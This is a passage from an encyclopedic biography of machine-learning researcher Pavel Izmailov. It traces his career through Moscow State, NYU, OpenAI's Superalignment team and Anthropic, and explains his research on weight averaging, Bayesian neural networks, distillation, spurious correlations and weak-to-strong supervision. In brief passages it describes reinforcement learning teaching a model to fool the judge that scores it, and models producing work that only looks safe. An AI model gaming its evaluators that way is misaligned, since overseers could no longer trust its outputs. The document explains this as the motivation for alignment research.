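# Pavel Izmailov: career and research from Moscow State University to OpenAI, Anthropic and NYU

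## Career from Moscow State University to Anthropic and NYU

Pavel Izmailov is a machine-learning researcher who studies how neural networks learn and how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He became an assistant professor at New York University (NYU) in the fall of 2025 and kept a research job at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Earlier he worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and ten years ago he was a student in Moscow working on the statistics of uncertainty. His website now lists his primary interests as reinforcement learning, reasoning, AI for science and AI alignment. The highlights he lists there include contributions to OpenAI's o1 and to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, press coverage of a project on supervising strong models with weak ones, and an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2022 International Conference on Machine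 Learning (ICML).

### Some basic ideas

A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into output numbers, such as scores for "cat" and "dog", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what each step does, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a procedure feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error, which researchers call the loss. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times.

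A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a big enough network can memorize them. It matters more how well a trained model does on cases outside its training data, which is called generalization. Generalization can fail in unexpected ways. For example, a network may do well on new photographs from the camera that took its training photographs but badly on photographs from another camera, a problem called distribution shift.

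Language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which needs no example of the right answer. The model produces an output, and a person, another model, or an automatic check scores it. An automatic check might test whether the answer to a sum is correct. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

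Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Reinforcement learning is one of the main tools for alignment, but it is also one of the reasons alignment is hard, because a model learns whatever earns a high score, and that may include fooling the judge that assigns the score if the judge can be fooled.

### Moscow

Pavel Izmailov's official NYU Tandon profile lists a bachelor's in applied mathematics and computer science from Lomonosov Moscow State University, a master's in operations research and information engineering from Cornell University, and a doctorate in computer science from NYU. It doesn't give dates for the degrees, so the chronology has to come from other documents.

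In Moscow, Izmailov worked in Dmitry Vetrov's Bayesian methods group. Bayesian methods assign probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity and update them as data arrive, so each prediction comes with a measure of its uncertainty. Vetrov heads the Deep Learning and Bayesian Methods Center at HSE University in Moscow, according to Yandex School of Data Analysis' *Dmitry Vetrov*. He studied at Moscow State and has been at HSE since 2014, according to HSE University's *Dmitry Vetrov*. Izmailov's public biographies do not give dates for his time in the group, but he spoke at its seminar, known as Bayesgroup, in 2019 and 2021, after moving to the United States, according to the list of talks on his site.

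His earliest papers concern Gaussian processes, a Bayesian technique for fitting a curve to data with a margin of error. The CSAuthors bibliography *Pavel Izmailov* starts with a 2016 paper on speeding up their use for classification. Gaussian processes are slow on large data sets because an exact calculation on *n* data points takes about *n*³ steps, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. A common remedy replaces the full data set with a smaller number *m* of representative points, called inducing inputs. This reduces the calculation to about *nm*² steps but loses detail if *m* is too small.

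Another paper, which Izmailov presented as a talk at the 2018 conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics, raised the number of inducing inputs into the billions by using the tensor train format, which stores a large table of numbers as a chain of small blocks. A grid with ten values along each of nine dimensions has a billion points, and a full table with one number per point would be unmanageable. For *d* dimensions with *k* values each, the tensor train format needs roughly *dkr*² numbers instead of *k*ᵈ, where *r* is a setting that trades accuracy against size. With *r* at ten, the table in this example needs about nine thousand numbers instead of a billion. Izmailov also helped write T3F, a software library for the same format, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2020.

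### Cornell, NYU and the doctorate

Andrew Gordon Wilson lists himself in his CV as Izmailov's primary advisor from August 2017 to May 2023. Wilson trained at British Columbia and Cambridge and specializes in Gaussian processes and Bayesian deep learning. From 2016 to 2019 he was an assistant professor in Cornell's department of operations research and information engineering, the field of Izmailov's master's degree. Wilson moved to NYU in 2019, and Izmailov's doctorate is from NYU. Izmailov most likely began his graduate studies with Wilson at Cornell, took his master's there, and followed him to New York to finish his doctorate.

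Izmailov and Wilson worked together closely. Wilson's publication list includes 18 refereed papers with Izmailov from 2018 to 2023, counting a conference paper and its extended journal version as one. Vetrov is also a coauthor on four of the earliest, from 2018 and 2019. Two of those four list Izmailov, Timur Garipov and Dmitrii Podoprikhin as equal first authors, so none of the three deserves sole credit for them. The Moscow papers on Gaussian processes are not on Wilson's list. The two groups therefore seem to have shared Izmailov as a student for a period around 2018, without a clean break from Moscow.

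The evidence for Izmailov's internships is weaker. The Org's *Pavel Izmailov*, an unofficial profile on a site that publishes company staff charts, lists him at Amazon Web Services in 2019 and at Google in 2020, 2021 and 2022. His own list of talks includes talks to teams at Google Brain and Perception in 2021 and at two Google Research meetings in July 2022. These only loosely support the Google dates for those two years, because outside visitors give such talks too.

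Izmailov finished in 2023 with a thesis called *Deconstructing Models and Methods in Deep Learning*. In February of that year, he gave a talk under the same title at the University of Maryland. In its abstract, Izmailov (2023) wrote that "we still understand surprisingly little about neural networks." Models are used to make real-world decisions where errors can have serious consequences, yet they often rely on spurious features (cues that happen to go along with the right answer in the training data), perform badly under small distribution shifts, and give inaccurate estimates of their own confidence. He therefore planned to study models and training procedures first, find their limitations, and use what he learned to build better methods. The talk covered loss surfaces (how the loss varies as the weights change), probabilistic deep learning, uncertainty estimation and robustness. His biography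 for the talk lists large models as one of several interests and does not mention alignment.

### OpenAI and the Superalignment team

According to The Org, Izmailov started at OpenAI in June 2023, the month after Wilson's supervision ended. In July the company set up its Superalignment team to find ways to align AI systems more capable than people. Hemmadi (2024) noted in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, published in the Canadian news outlet The Logic, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded the team. Jan Leike led it with him. Izmailov joined the team and later worked on models that reason through problems in several steps.

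The team was concerned about the reliance on human judges in reinforcement learning. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of a model's answers they prefer, and training pushes the model toward that kind of answer. This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. NYU Tandon, in its welcome to Izmailov as a new faculty member, describes the problem he took up in those terms, saying that future models may act in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably. A reviewer who cannot follow a very long computer program cannot say whether it is safe, and may reward a program that merely looks safe. The team published its first results in December 2023 in the weak-to-strong generalization paper, which Izmailov co-authored. He presented the work at the OpenAI Forum in January 2024 and at a Columbia University seminar in February.

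By then the team's position inside the company had become awkward, after Sutskever took part in the board's attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman was back within days. Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024. His statement, as Fortune (2024) reported it, gave no safety reason for leaving and expressed confidence that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned at the same time, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team later that month, less than a year after founding it.

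Izmailov's own exit came before these events. It is the most widely repeated episode of his career and one of the worst documented.

### The dismissal report of April 2024

In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. It named Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team and an ally of Sutskever, and Izmailov, whom it described as a researcher on reasoning who had also spent time on the safety team. The reporters, Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo, cited one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation and said it was not clear what information was involved.

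The allegation remains unconfirmed. OpenAI did not immediately respond to The Logic's request for comment, according to Hemmadi's briefing of 12 April. No public statement from Izmailov or the company about his departure has come to light. His later biographies list OpenAI as a former employer without describing how he left.

The other outlets that carried the story were repeating The Information, so their number adds no weight to it. Several also changed it. Gizmodo's *Leopold Aschenbrenner & Pavel Izmailov* says the leaks went "to journalists", a detail missing from the opening paragraphs of The Information's article, where the allegation appears. Gizmodo also kept the word "allegedly" for Aschenbrenner but dropped it for Izmailov, which turned an accusation from one unnamed person into a statement of fact about him. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*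 guessed that the leak concerned Q*, an OpenAI project on reasoning, on the grounds that this had been the company's only major recent leak and that the two men's research fields seemed to fit. Neither point connects Izmailov to that leak, and the guess deserves no credence.

Silicon UK, citing The Information, wrote that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. The opening paragraphs of The Information's article mention a different investigation, the board-led inquiry that cleared Altman over the events before his brief removal. Silicon UK may have confused the two. Either way, its report is not independent evidence that OpenAI investigated Izmailov and found something.

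Aschenbrenner gave his side on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. He said OpenAI had told him that a major reason for his dismissal was a memo criticizing the company's security, which he had shared with board members. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said the immediate trigger was a document on safety and security measures that he had sent to outside researchers. OpenAI said the document contained sensitive information, which he denied. An OpenAI spokesperson said the concerns he had raised were not the reason for his departure, according to NDTV.

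The memo, the document and the warning from OpenAI's personnel department all concerned Aschenbrenner, as did the spokesperson's reply. Although the same news item had introduced both men, none of this is evidence for or against Izmailov, whose case could have been similar or entirely different.

Izmailov left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, though the exact date is slightly uncertain. The Org lists him there until May 2024, some weeks after the news of his dismissal. The two dates need not conflict, because an employment contract can run past the last working day and profiles of this sort are seldom exact.

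### Anthropic and the return to NYU

The Org also lists him as joining Anthropic in May 2024 as a member of technical staff. No official document confirms the month. The first firm evidence that he worked there is a spring 2025 speaker biography for an alignment workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In *Keynote 6*, Izmailov (2025) described himself as a researcher at Anthropic who had contributed to Claude 3.7 and had previously worked at OpenAI.

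The ICLR biography is a better guide here than Izmailov's own website. As late as October 2025, the site's talks page still introduced him as a research scientist at OpenAI. That introduction was out of date, since the same page said his NYU appointment would begin in the fall of 2025, and its newest talk dates from March 2024. If he wrote the introduction while he was at OpenAI, he had already arranged the professorship by the spring of 2024, well over a year before it started. Wilson's CV gives the same sequence, with Izmailov "Now at Anthropic, then Assistant Professor at NYU". On that reading, he arranged the NYU post before leaving OpenAI and went to Anthropic knowing that he would return to New York.

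At NYU, his main appointment is in the computer science and engineering department of the Tandon School of Engineering. He also has a secondary, courtesy appointment in the computer science department of the Courant Institute, where Wilson is a professor, and belongs to CILVR, an NYU machine learning research group. He began teaching immediately, and lists the graduate machine learning course, CS-GY 6923, for fall 2025 and spring 2026.

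Izmailov stayed at Anthropic when he joined NYU. He gave both affiliations in *Research Questions, Directions and Thoughts in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Izmailov, 2025), a note for a CILVR seminar on 10 December 2025. According to the show notes for The MAD Podcast's *The Evaluators Are Being Evaluated* (2026), an interview published on 15 January, he splits his time between the company and the university. How he divides it is not public. His publications page still listed both posts in March 2026, which is the latest dated evidence that he held both. Whether he still did at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

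## Experiments on weight averaging and Bayesian neural networks

Izmailov's earliest papers reduced the computation needed to use Gaussian processes. The first sped up the fitting of classification models that use inducing inputs, which are points that stand in for a full data set. *Scalable Gaussian Processes with Billions of Inducing Inputs via Tensor Train Decomposition* (Izmailov, Novikov and Kropotov, 2017) then made it practical to place these points on a dense grid. Wilson and Hannes Nickisch had published a grid method in 2015, but it was impractical above four input dimensions. With the tensor train format, the computation grew only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

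On an airline data set with about six million records and eight features, the new grid had 20⁸ points, or 25.6 billion, and the model classified 69.4% of cases correctly. The rival method's figure was 66.5%, but it came from a plot in an earlier paper that gave few details of the set-up, so the comparison is rough. The three authors also admitted that in early tests their method gave worse uncertainty estimates than existing methods, a serious drawback because people use the technique largely for those estimates.

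### Low-loss paths between trained networks

In 2018 Izmailov turned to the geometry of neural networks. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with millions of dimensions. The loss is like the height of the ground at that point, and training moves the weights downhill. Two training runs that start from different random weights end at different low points, and the loss is usually high along the straight line between them. Researchers therefore tended to picture the low points as isolated pits.

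In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues found that paths of low loss connect the weights of separately trained networks. They trained two networks, kept both sets of weights fixed, and joined them with two line segments that met at a third point, initially halfway between them. At each step, they picked a random position on this path, measured the loss of the network there, and moved the third point slightly to reduce that loss.

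For a VGG-16 network sorting small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, the error reached 90% in the middle of the straight line, which is no better than guessing. The error stayed almost constant along the bent paths.

Such a path could be trivial, because a network's weights can be rescaled without changing its outputs. To rule this out, the team averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of another network on the path. From about 40% of the way along, the pair did as well as the two independently trained endpoints together, so the networks on the path differed in their predictions. Felix Draxler and colleagues independently discovered the same kind of path at the same time, using a technique from quantum chemistry. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021), which Izmailov did not co-write,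 extended the finding from paths to low-loss regions with many dimensions.

The practical result was a fast way to train an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rises and falls every two to four epochs (passes through the training data), and the procedure saves a network each time the rate is lowest. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the ensemble cut the error of a 164-layer network from 21.5% to 20.2% with the same training time. But making predictions with an ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computing as with a single network.

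### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, removed that cost by averaging the weights instead of the predictions, which leaves a single network. Their procedure, stochastic weight averaging, has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way, typically for about three quarters of the normal time.
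2. Continue with a learning rate that stays fairly high, or that repeatedly drops and jumps back up, so that the weights keep moving instead of settling.
3. After each epoch, or at the lowest point of each cycle, add the current weights to a running average.
4. Keep only the average. If the network rescales its internal signals with batch normalization, pass the training data through it once more to recompute the scales.

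If the average already covers *n* sets of weights, the update is:

new average = (*n* × old average + current weights) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 1)², and training passes through the weights 0.8, 1.3 and 0.9, with losses of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01. The running average starts at 0.8, moves to (0.8 + 1.3)/2 = 1.05, and ends at (2 × 1.05 + 0.9)/3 = 1.0, where the loss is zero, lower than at any of the three weights. Averaging helps here because the weights lie on both sides of the best value. Averaging 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 would give 1.2, which is worse than 1.1.

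Real networks have no such guarantee, so Izmailov and his coauthors relied on measurements. In their account, ordinary training stops near the edge of a broad region of low training loss. The region of low test error has a similar shape but is shifted slightly, so a point at the edge may do badly on new data while a central point still does well. Their averaged networks often had slightly higher training loss than conventional ones and clearly lower test error, which fits this account. It is less certain that flatness itself causes good generalization. The paper cites Laurent Dinh and colleagues, who argued that no existing definition of sharpness can explain generalization on its own.

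A short calculation shows why one averaged network can replace an ensemble. Let *f* be the network's prediction and Δᵢ the difference between the *i*th set of weights and the average *w̄*. For small differences,

*f*(*w*ᵢ) ≈ *f*(*w̄*) + ∇*f*(*w̄*) · Δᵢ

with an error of order Δ². The differences Δᵢ add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes when one averages the predictions. What remains is *f*(*w̄*), the prediction of the averaged network, plus the small error. In a test on CIFAR-100, the averaged network and the ensemble gave the same label to 95.26% of images, while successive members of the ensemble agreed with each other on at most 87.33%.

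The calculation also shows the limit of weight averaging, which needs weights that lie close together, as they do within one training run. The midpoint between two separately trained networks has high loss, as the path experiments had found.

The accuracy gains were modest but consistent, as these percentages of correct test answers show:

| Network and data | Conventional training | Averaging, same training time | Averaging, 1.5 times the training time |
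|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.18 | 96.45 | 96.79 |

The last column is also a fair comparison, because the researchers had set the normal training time at the point where conventional training stopped improving. Their result on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, is weaker evidence. Ten epochs of averaging raised a ResNet-50 network's accuracy from 76.15% to 76.97%, but the conventional network received no extra epochs. In a run on CIFAR-100 with a fixed learning rate from the start, the individual networks were about 65% accurate, while the network made by averaging their weights was 81.7% accurate.

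The method adds almost no computation to training, and it soon reached practitioners. Izmailov's publication list links to explanations of it on the blogs of PyTorch and fast.ai, two software libraries for training neural networks.

### From an average to a probability distribution

An averaged network still gives only one answer, with no reliable measure of doubt. Bayesian methods supply one by treating the weights *w* as unknown. The prior, *p*(*w*), is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The posterior, *p*(*w* | *D*), is the updated distribution after training data *D*, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under those weights:

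*p*(*w* | *D*) ∝ *p*(*D* | *w*) *p*(*w*)

Bayesian model averaging then predicts the output *y* for a new input *x* with every setting of the weights at once, and gives the more probable settings more say:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a neural network. Researchers usually approximate it by drawing some sets of weights from the posterior and averaging their predictions, but drawing them is hard too.

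*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) presents a method called SWAG, which fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the weights that training passes through during the averaging run. Izmailov is third of the paper's five authors and is listed as an equal contributor with Wesley Maddox and Timur Garipov. The running average of the weights gives the distribution's center, and a second running average, of the squared weights, gives the spread of each weight. SWAG also stores the last few deviations from the average to record which weights tend to move together. To make a prediction, it draws 30 sets of weights from the distribution and averages their outputs.

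In the one-weight example, the mean of the squares is (0.64 + 1.69 + 0.81)/3, or about 1.047. Subtracting the square of the mean, which is 1, leaves a variance of about 0.047 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. New samples would mostly fall between 0.8 and 1.2.

Researchers often judge such methods by their negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better. On CIFAR-100, one SWAG model scored 0.6595, while an ensemble of three ordinary networks scored 0.6922. It took an ensemble of five to beat SWAG, scoring 0.6478 with five times the training compute.

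The evidence for SWAG comes from results like these. Maddox and colleagues tested the assumptions of the theory that inspired SWAG and found that they fail for deep networks. They also expected SWAG to underestimate uncertainty in most directions in weight space, because a training run explores only a few of the millions available.

### Sampling the real posterior

SWAG was one of many approximations that needed little compute. As far as Izmailov and his next co-authors knew, nobody had compared any of these approximations with the true posterior of a practical network. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Sharad Vikram, Matthew Hoffman and Wilson set out to make that comparison, however much compute it took. Izmailov was the first author, and Vikram and Hoffman worked at Google Research.

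Izmailov and his coauthors used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over a landscape where more probable weights are at lower points. The method gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position to correct for errors in the simulation. In the long run, the accepted points are samples from the true posterior. Each small step needs the gradient of the loss over the entire training set, whereas a step of ordinary training uses a small batch.

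The main experiment used a 20-layer network and 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. Each sample took 70,248 steps. The team ran three chains of 290 samples each and discarded the first 50 from each chain, leaving 720. The three chains took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 150 for the ResNet-164 network in the weight-averaging experiments. The large runs used 512 of Google's TPU chips.

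The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ordinary test images and on copies corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage. SGLD, in the third row, is a sampling method that adds noise to ordinary training and takes little compute.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Single conventional network | 83.44 | 71.04 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49 | 76.99 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 78.80 |
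| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.64 | 70.91 |

The most faithful Bayesian method performed best on ordinary images. Its six-point lead over a single network is somewhat inflated, because the team trained every method without data augmentation, the common practice of adding randomly altered copies of the training images. They left out augmentation because it has no clean Bayesian interpretation.

In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks do well only with a "cold" posterior, one that researchers have artificially sharpened. Izmailov and his co-authors reran Wenzel's code and found that the effect disappeared without data augmentation.

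The experiment also challenged many researchers' view of ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. The ensemble's top prediction matched that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 91.5% of test images, compared with 88.8% for mean-field variational inference, a standard Bayesian approximation.

It is impossible to prove how close the samples came to the true posterior. Separate chains agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 by a standard diagnostic, but they clearly disagreed on some individual weights. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the sampling was good enough for studying predictions but called the method impractical for most real uses.

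### Why faithful averaging fails on shifted data

The most faithful Bayesian method did worst on the corrupted images, which was surprising because people often recommend Bayesian methods for such data. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) explained why. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the right answer for each input the same. Izmailov was again first author, with Patrick Nicholson, Sanae Lotfi and Wilson.

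Their simplest case is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weights for those corners have no effect on any training example. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as the prior, and every sample from it gives them random values. If noise later lights up the corners, the network multiplies it by these random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

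Conventional training avoids this because it usually includes a penalty on large weights. The data don't affect the unused weights, so the penalty pushes them to zero and the network ignores the corners. Averaging over many random weights does not have the same effect, because the layers above are nonlinear and keep the errors from canceling out. The problem mostly goes away in linear models, where the errors cancel.

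The same argument applies to any combination of inputs that stays constant in training, not only to black pixels. For example, two neighboring pixels might always have equal values. The team tested this on MNIST by adding noise only along directions in which the training images hardly vary. This lowered the Bayesian network's accuracy while leaving the conventional network's intact. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian network was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the conventional one.

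It also explains why methods that need less computation have performed well. An ensemble consists of conventionally trained networks, and SWAG builds its distribution around the training path of one such network, so both inherit the near-zero weights. Their robustness did not show that they approximated the posterior well.

As a remedy, the authors proposed a prior with little spread in the directions where the training inputs do not vary. It helped with most corruptions and made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles, though they still did worse than a single conventional network when the contrast was altered. Because sampling requires a lot of computation, all the new experiments used small networks.

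### The marginal likelihood and the ICML award

Another common use of Bayesian methods is to choose between models. The standard score is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model *M* would produce the observed data if one drew its weights at random from the prior:

*p*(*D* | *M*) = ∫ *p*(*D* | *w*, *M*) *p*(*w* | *M*) d*w*

The marginal likelihood automatically favors simpler models. A flexible model can produce many different data sets, so it must give each of them a low probability. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) accept the marginal likelihood as a good way to test fixed hypotheses. General relativity, for example, allowed only a narrow range of orbits for Mercury, so the observed orbit supported it more strongly than it supported theories that could have fitted almost any orbit. They object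 to using the marginal likelihood to predict which model will do best after training.

Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and four tosses give a tail and then three heads. A model that assumes a fair coin gives this sequence a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Another model has a uniform prior, which treats every chance of heads *q* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Its marginal likelihood is the integral of *q*³(1 − *q*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20. The fair-coin model therefore has the higher marginal likelihood, but the uniform-prior model predicts better. After the four tosses, it puts the chance of heads at 2/3, much closer to the true 75% than 1/2 is. Over many new tosses, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the actual outcomes is about 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the fair-coin model.

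This is because the marginal likelihood is also a product of predictions, each made from the data before it. For the uniform-prior model these are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5, which multiply to 1/20. The 1/3, a poor prediction made after seeing a single tail, counts as much as the final 3/5, although only the later predictions indicate how the trained model will perform.

The paper found the same problem in neural networks, where models with a higher marginal likelihood sometimes generalized worse. The marginal likelihood can also be high for a model whose prior is already concentrated on a memorized solution. Lotfi and colleagues noted on their conference poster that it can be much higher for one of two models that make identical predictions.

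Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the later predictions. Suppose the coin gives another tail and three heads. Over all eight tosses the two models are almost level, at 1/252 for the uniform prior and 1/256 for the fair coin. Over the last four alone, the uniform-prior model, which predicts better, is clearly ahead, with 5/63 against 1/16. However, this score depends on the order of the data. If both tails had come at the end, the uniform-prior model would have scored only 5/252. The paper gives a version that does not depend on order, but averaging the logarithms of the scores over all orders of these eight tosses leaves the uniform-prior model only slightly ahead.

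The conditional score is similar to cross-validation, an older practice of training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Fong and Holmes had already shown, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, that the full marginal likelihood equals cross-validation averaged over every possible size of test set, including tests of a model trained on no data. Lotfi and colleagues say their score has a practical advantage over ordinary cross-validation because it can tune thousands of settings at once. They concede that optimizing it directly can still lead to overfitting.

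Andreas Kirsch of the University of Oxford challenged the paper in a post for the ICLR conference's blog track, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*. He questioned the paper's assumptions and evaluation, especially whether the conditional score is useful in deep learning. In a related poster, *Bayesian Model Selection*, Kirsch (2023) argued that Occam's razor and Bayesian model selection are both ambiguous when there are several data points and objectives.

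The paper won one of ten Outstanding Paper awards at ICML in 2022. According to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2022 outstanding paper award winners* (2022), the awards go to "strong representatives of solid theoretical and empirical work in the field". Sanae Lotfi was the first of the paper's five authors, and Izmailov was the second.

Bayesian methods have since become a smaller part of his work. On the website he updated after joining NYU, Izmailov puts them last among seven research interests, and his newest listed paper on the subject is from 2024.

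## Experiments on misleading data and weaker supervisors

From 2021, Izmailov also studied what a network learns when its training signal is partly wrong. The signal may come from another network that makes mistakes, or from labels that correlate with something irrelevant in the image. In both cases, training pushes the network partly toward the wrong behavior, and his experiments measured how far.

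### Students that fail to copy their teachers

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers use it to compress a large model or an ensemble into a model that needs less computation to run, and the usual explanation is that the teacher's knowledge passes to the student. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), by Samuel Stanton, Izmailov and three colleagues, tested that explanation by measuring generalization and fidelity separately. Generalization was measured by the student's test accuracy, and fidelity was the share of new cases on which the student and teacher gave the same top answer.

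The team trained its students on the teacher's outputs, without the true labels. For a small network reading handwritten digits, distillation worked as expected, and with enough images the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test cases. For a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student had the same architecture as its teacher and could therefore have matched it perfectly. When there were few training images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and adding images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy.

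A student that copies its teacher perfectly makes the same mistakes, so it can be more accurate than its teacher only if it copies imperfectly. When the teacher was an ensemble, which is much more accurate than a single student, students that copied it more closely tended to be more accurate, though the closest copy was not always the most accurate.

Stanton and colleagues then found that the low fidelity came mainly from the optimization, since the students did not match their teachers even on the images they had trained on. In a simplified test with a 20-layer network, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. A larger student did little to improve fidelity, and more varied training images helped only slightly, with agreement reaching 86% at best. The problem also appeared with another architecture, on ImageNet, and in a text task.

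The team also started students from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With a quarter or less of the teacher's weights, training ended at a separate, worse minimum of the loss, but with 37.5% the student ended in the same low region as the teacher and agreed with it nearly 100% of the time. So a good solution existed, but ordinary training from a random start did not find it.

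Later studies have confirmed that students copy their teachers imperfectly, but they differ on how much this matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found fidelity below 100% in every case, but on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between agreement and performance in language models.

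### Retraining the last layer

Training data can mislead a model even when every label is correct, because the data may contain spurious correlations. These are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what makes the label true. For example, networks trained to detect pneumonia relied on metal tokens in X-rays from particular hospitals.

A standard test for this problem is Waterbirds, a dataset that other researchers made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, water or land, so a network can get a nearly perfect score using the background alone. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird type and background, exposes this shortcut.

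Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that such a network does learn to recognize birds but gives the background too much weight. A network trained on the usual images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray, its accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on gray backgrounds. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background improved from 38.4% to 94% with the same change.

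That suggested a cheap repair:

1. Train the whole network on all the data in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class, and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a small set of examples in which every group is equally common.
4. Train a new last layer on that set. The team did this ten times with different balanced samples and averaged the weights.

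A simplified example shows why this works. Let the waterbird score be *a* × bird + *b* × background, where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. If training gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In balanced data the background doesn't predict the type of bird, so retraining moves *b* toward zero and the same bird scores about +1.

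The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Waterbirds and three other datasets. The CelebA task is to identify hair color in photographs of celebrities, where blond men make up only 1% of the data. The MultiNLI task is to classify how two sentences relate, and the CivilComments task is to determine whether an online comment is toxic.

| Data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
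|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The average falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer. Group DRO, a leading method that retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it performs badly, did slightly better on CelebA, clearly better on MultiNLI and slightly worse on the other two. But it needs group labels for the entire training set, while last-layer retraining needs them only for a small dataset.

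The method still requires someone to know what the shortcut is and label a balanced set of examples. Kirichenko and colleagues replied that nearly every rival method also used such labels, at least for tuning, and a 2023 follow-up that Izmailov co-wrote removed the need for a balanced set. A harder limit is that the network must already contain the useful features. In one test, the task was to tell cars from trucks, but a simple digit above each vehicle predicted the label perfectly. The network's features then held too little information for the method to work well.

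Polina Kirichenko and Izmailov are equal first authors of the paper, which the ICLR conference selected for a spotlight presentation in 2023.

### A weak model supervising a strong one

In both projects, the researchers had correct answers available. On OpenAI's Superalignment team, Izmailov worked on the case where nobody has them and training a model on people's labels might teach it their mistakes.

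No superhuman model was available for an experiment, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a much stronger model in place of the superhuman system. In the most extreme pairing, a small model from the GPT-4 family, at about the level of GPT-2, supervised GPT-4. The largest model in the study used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

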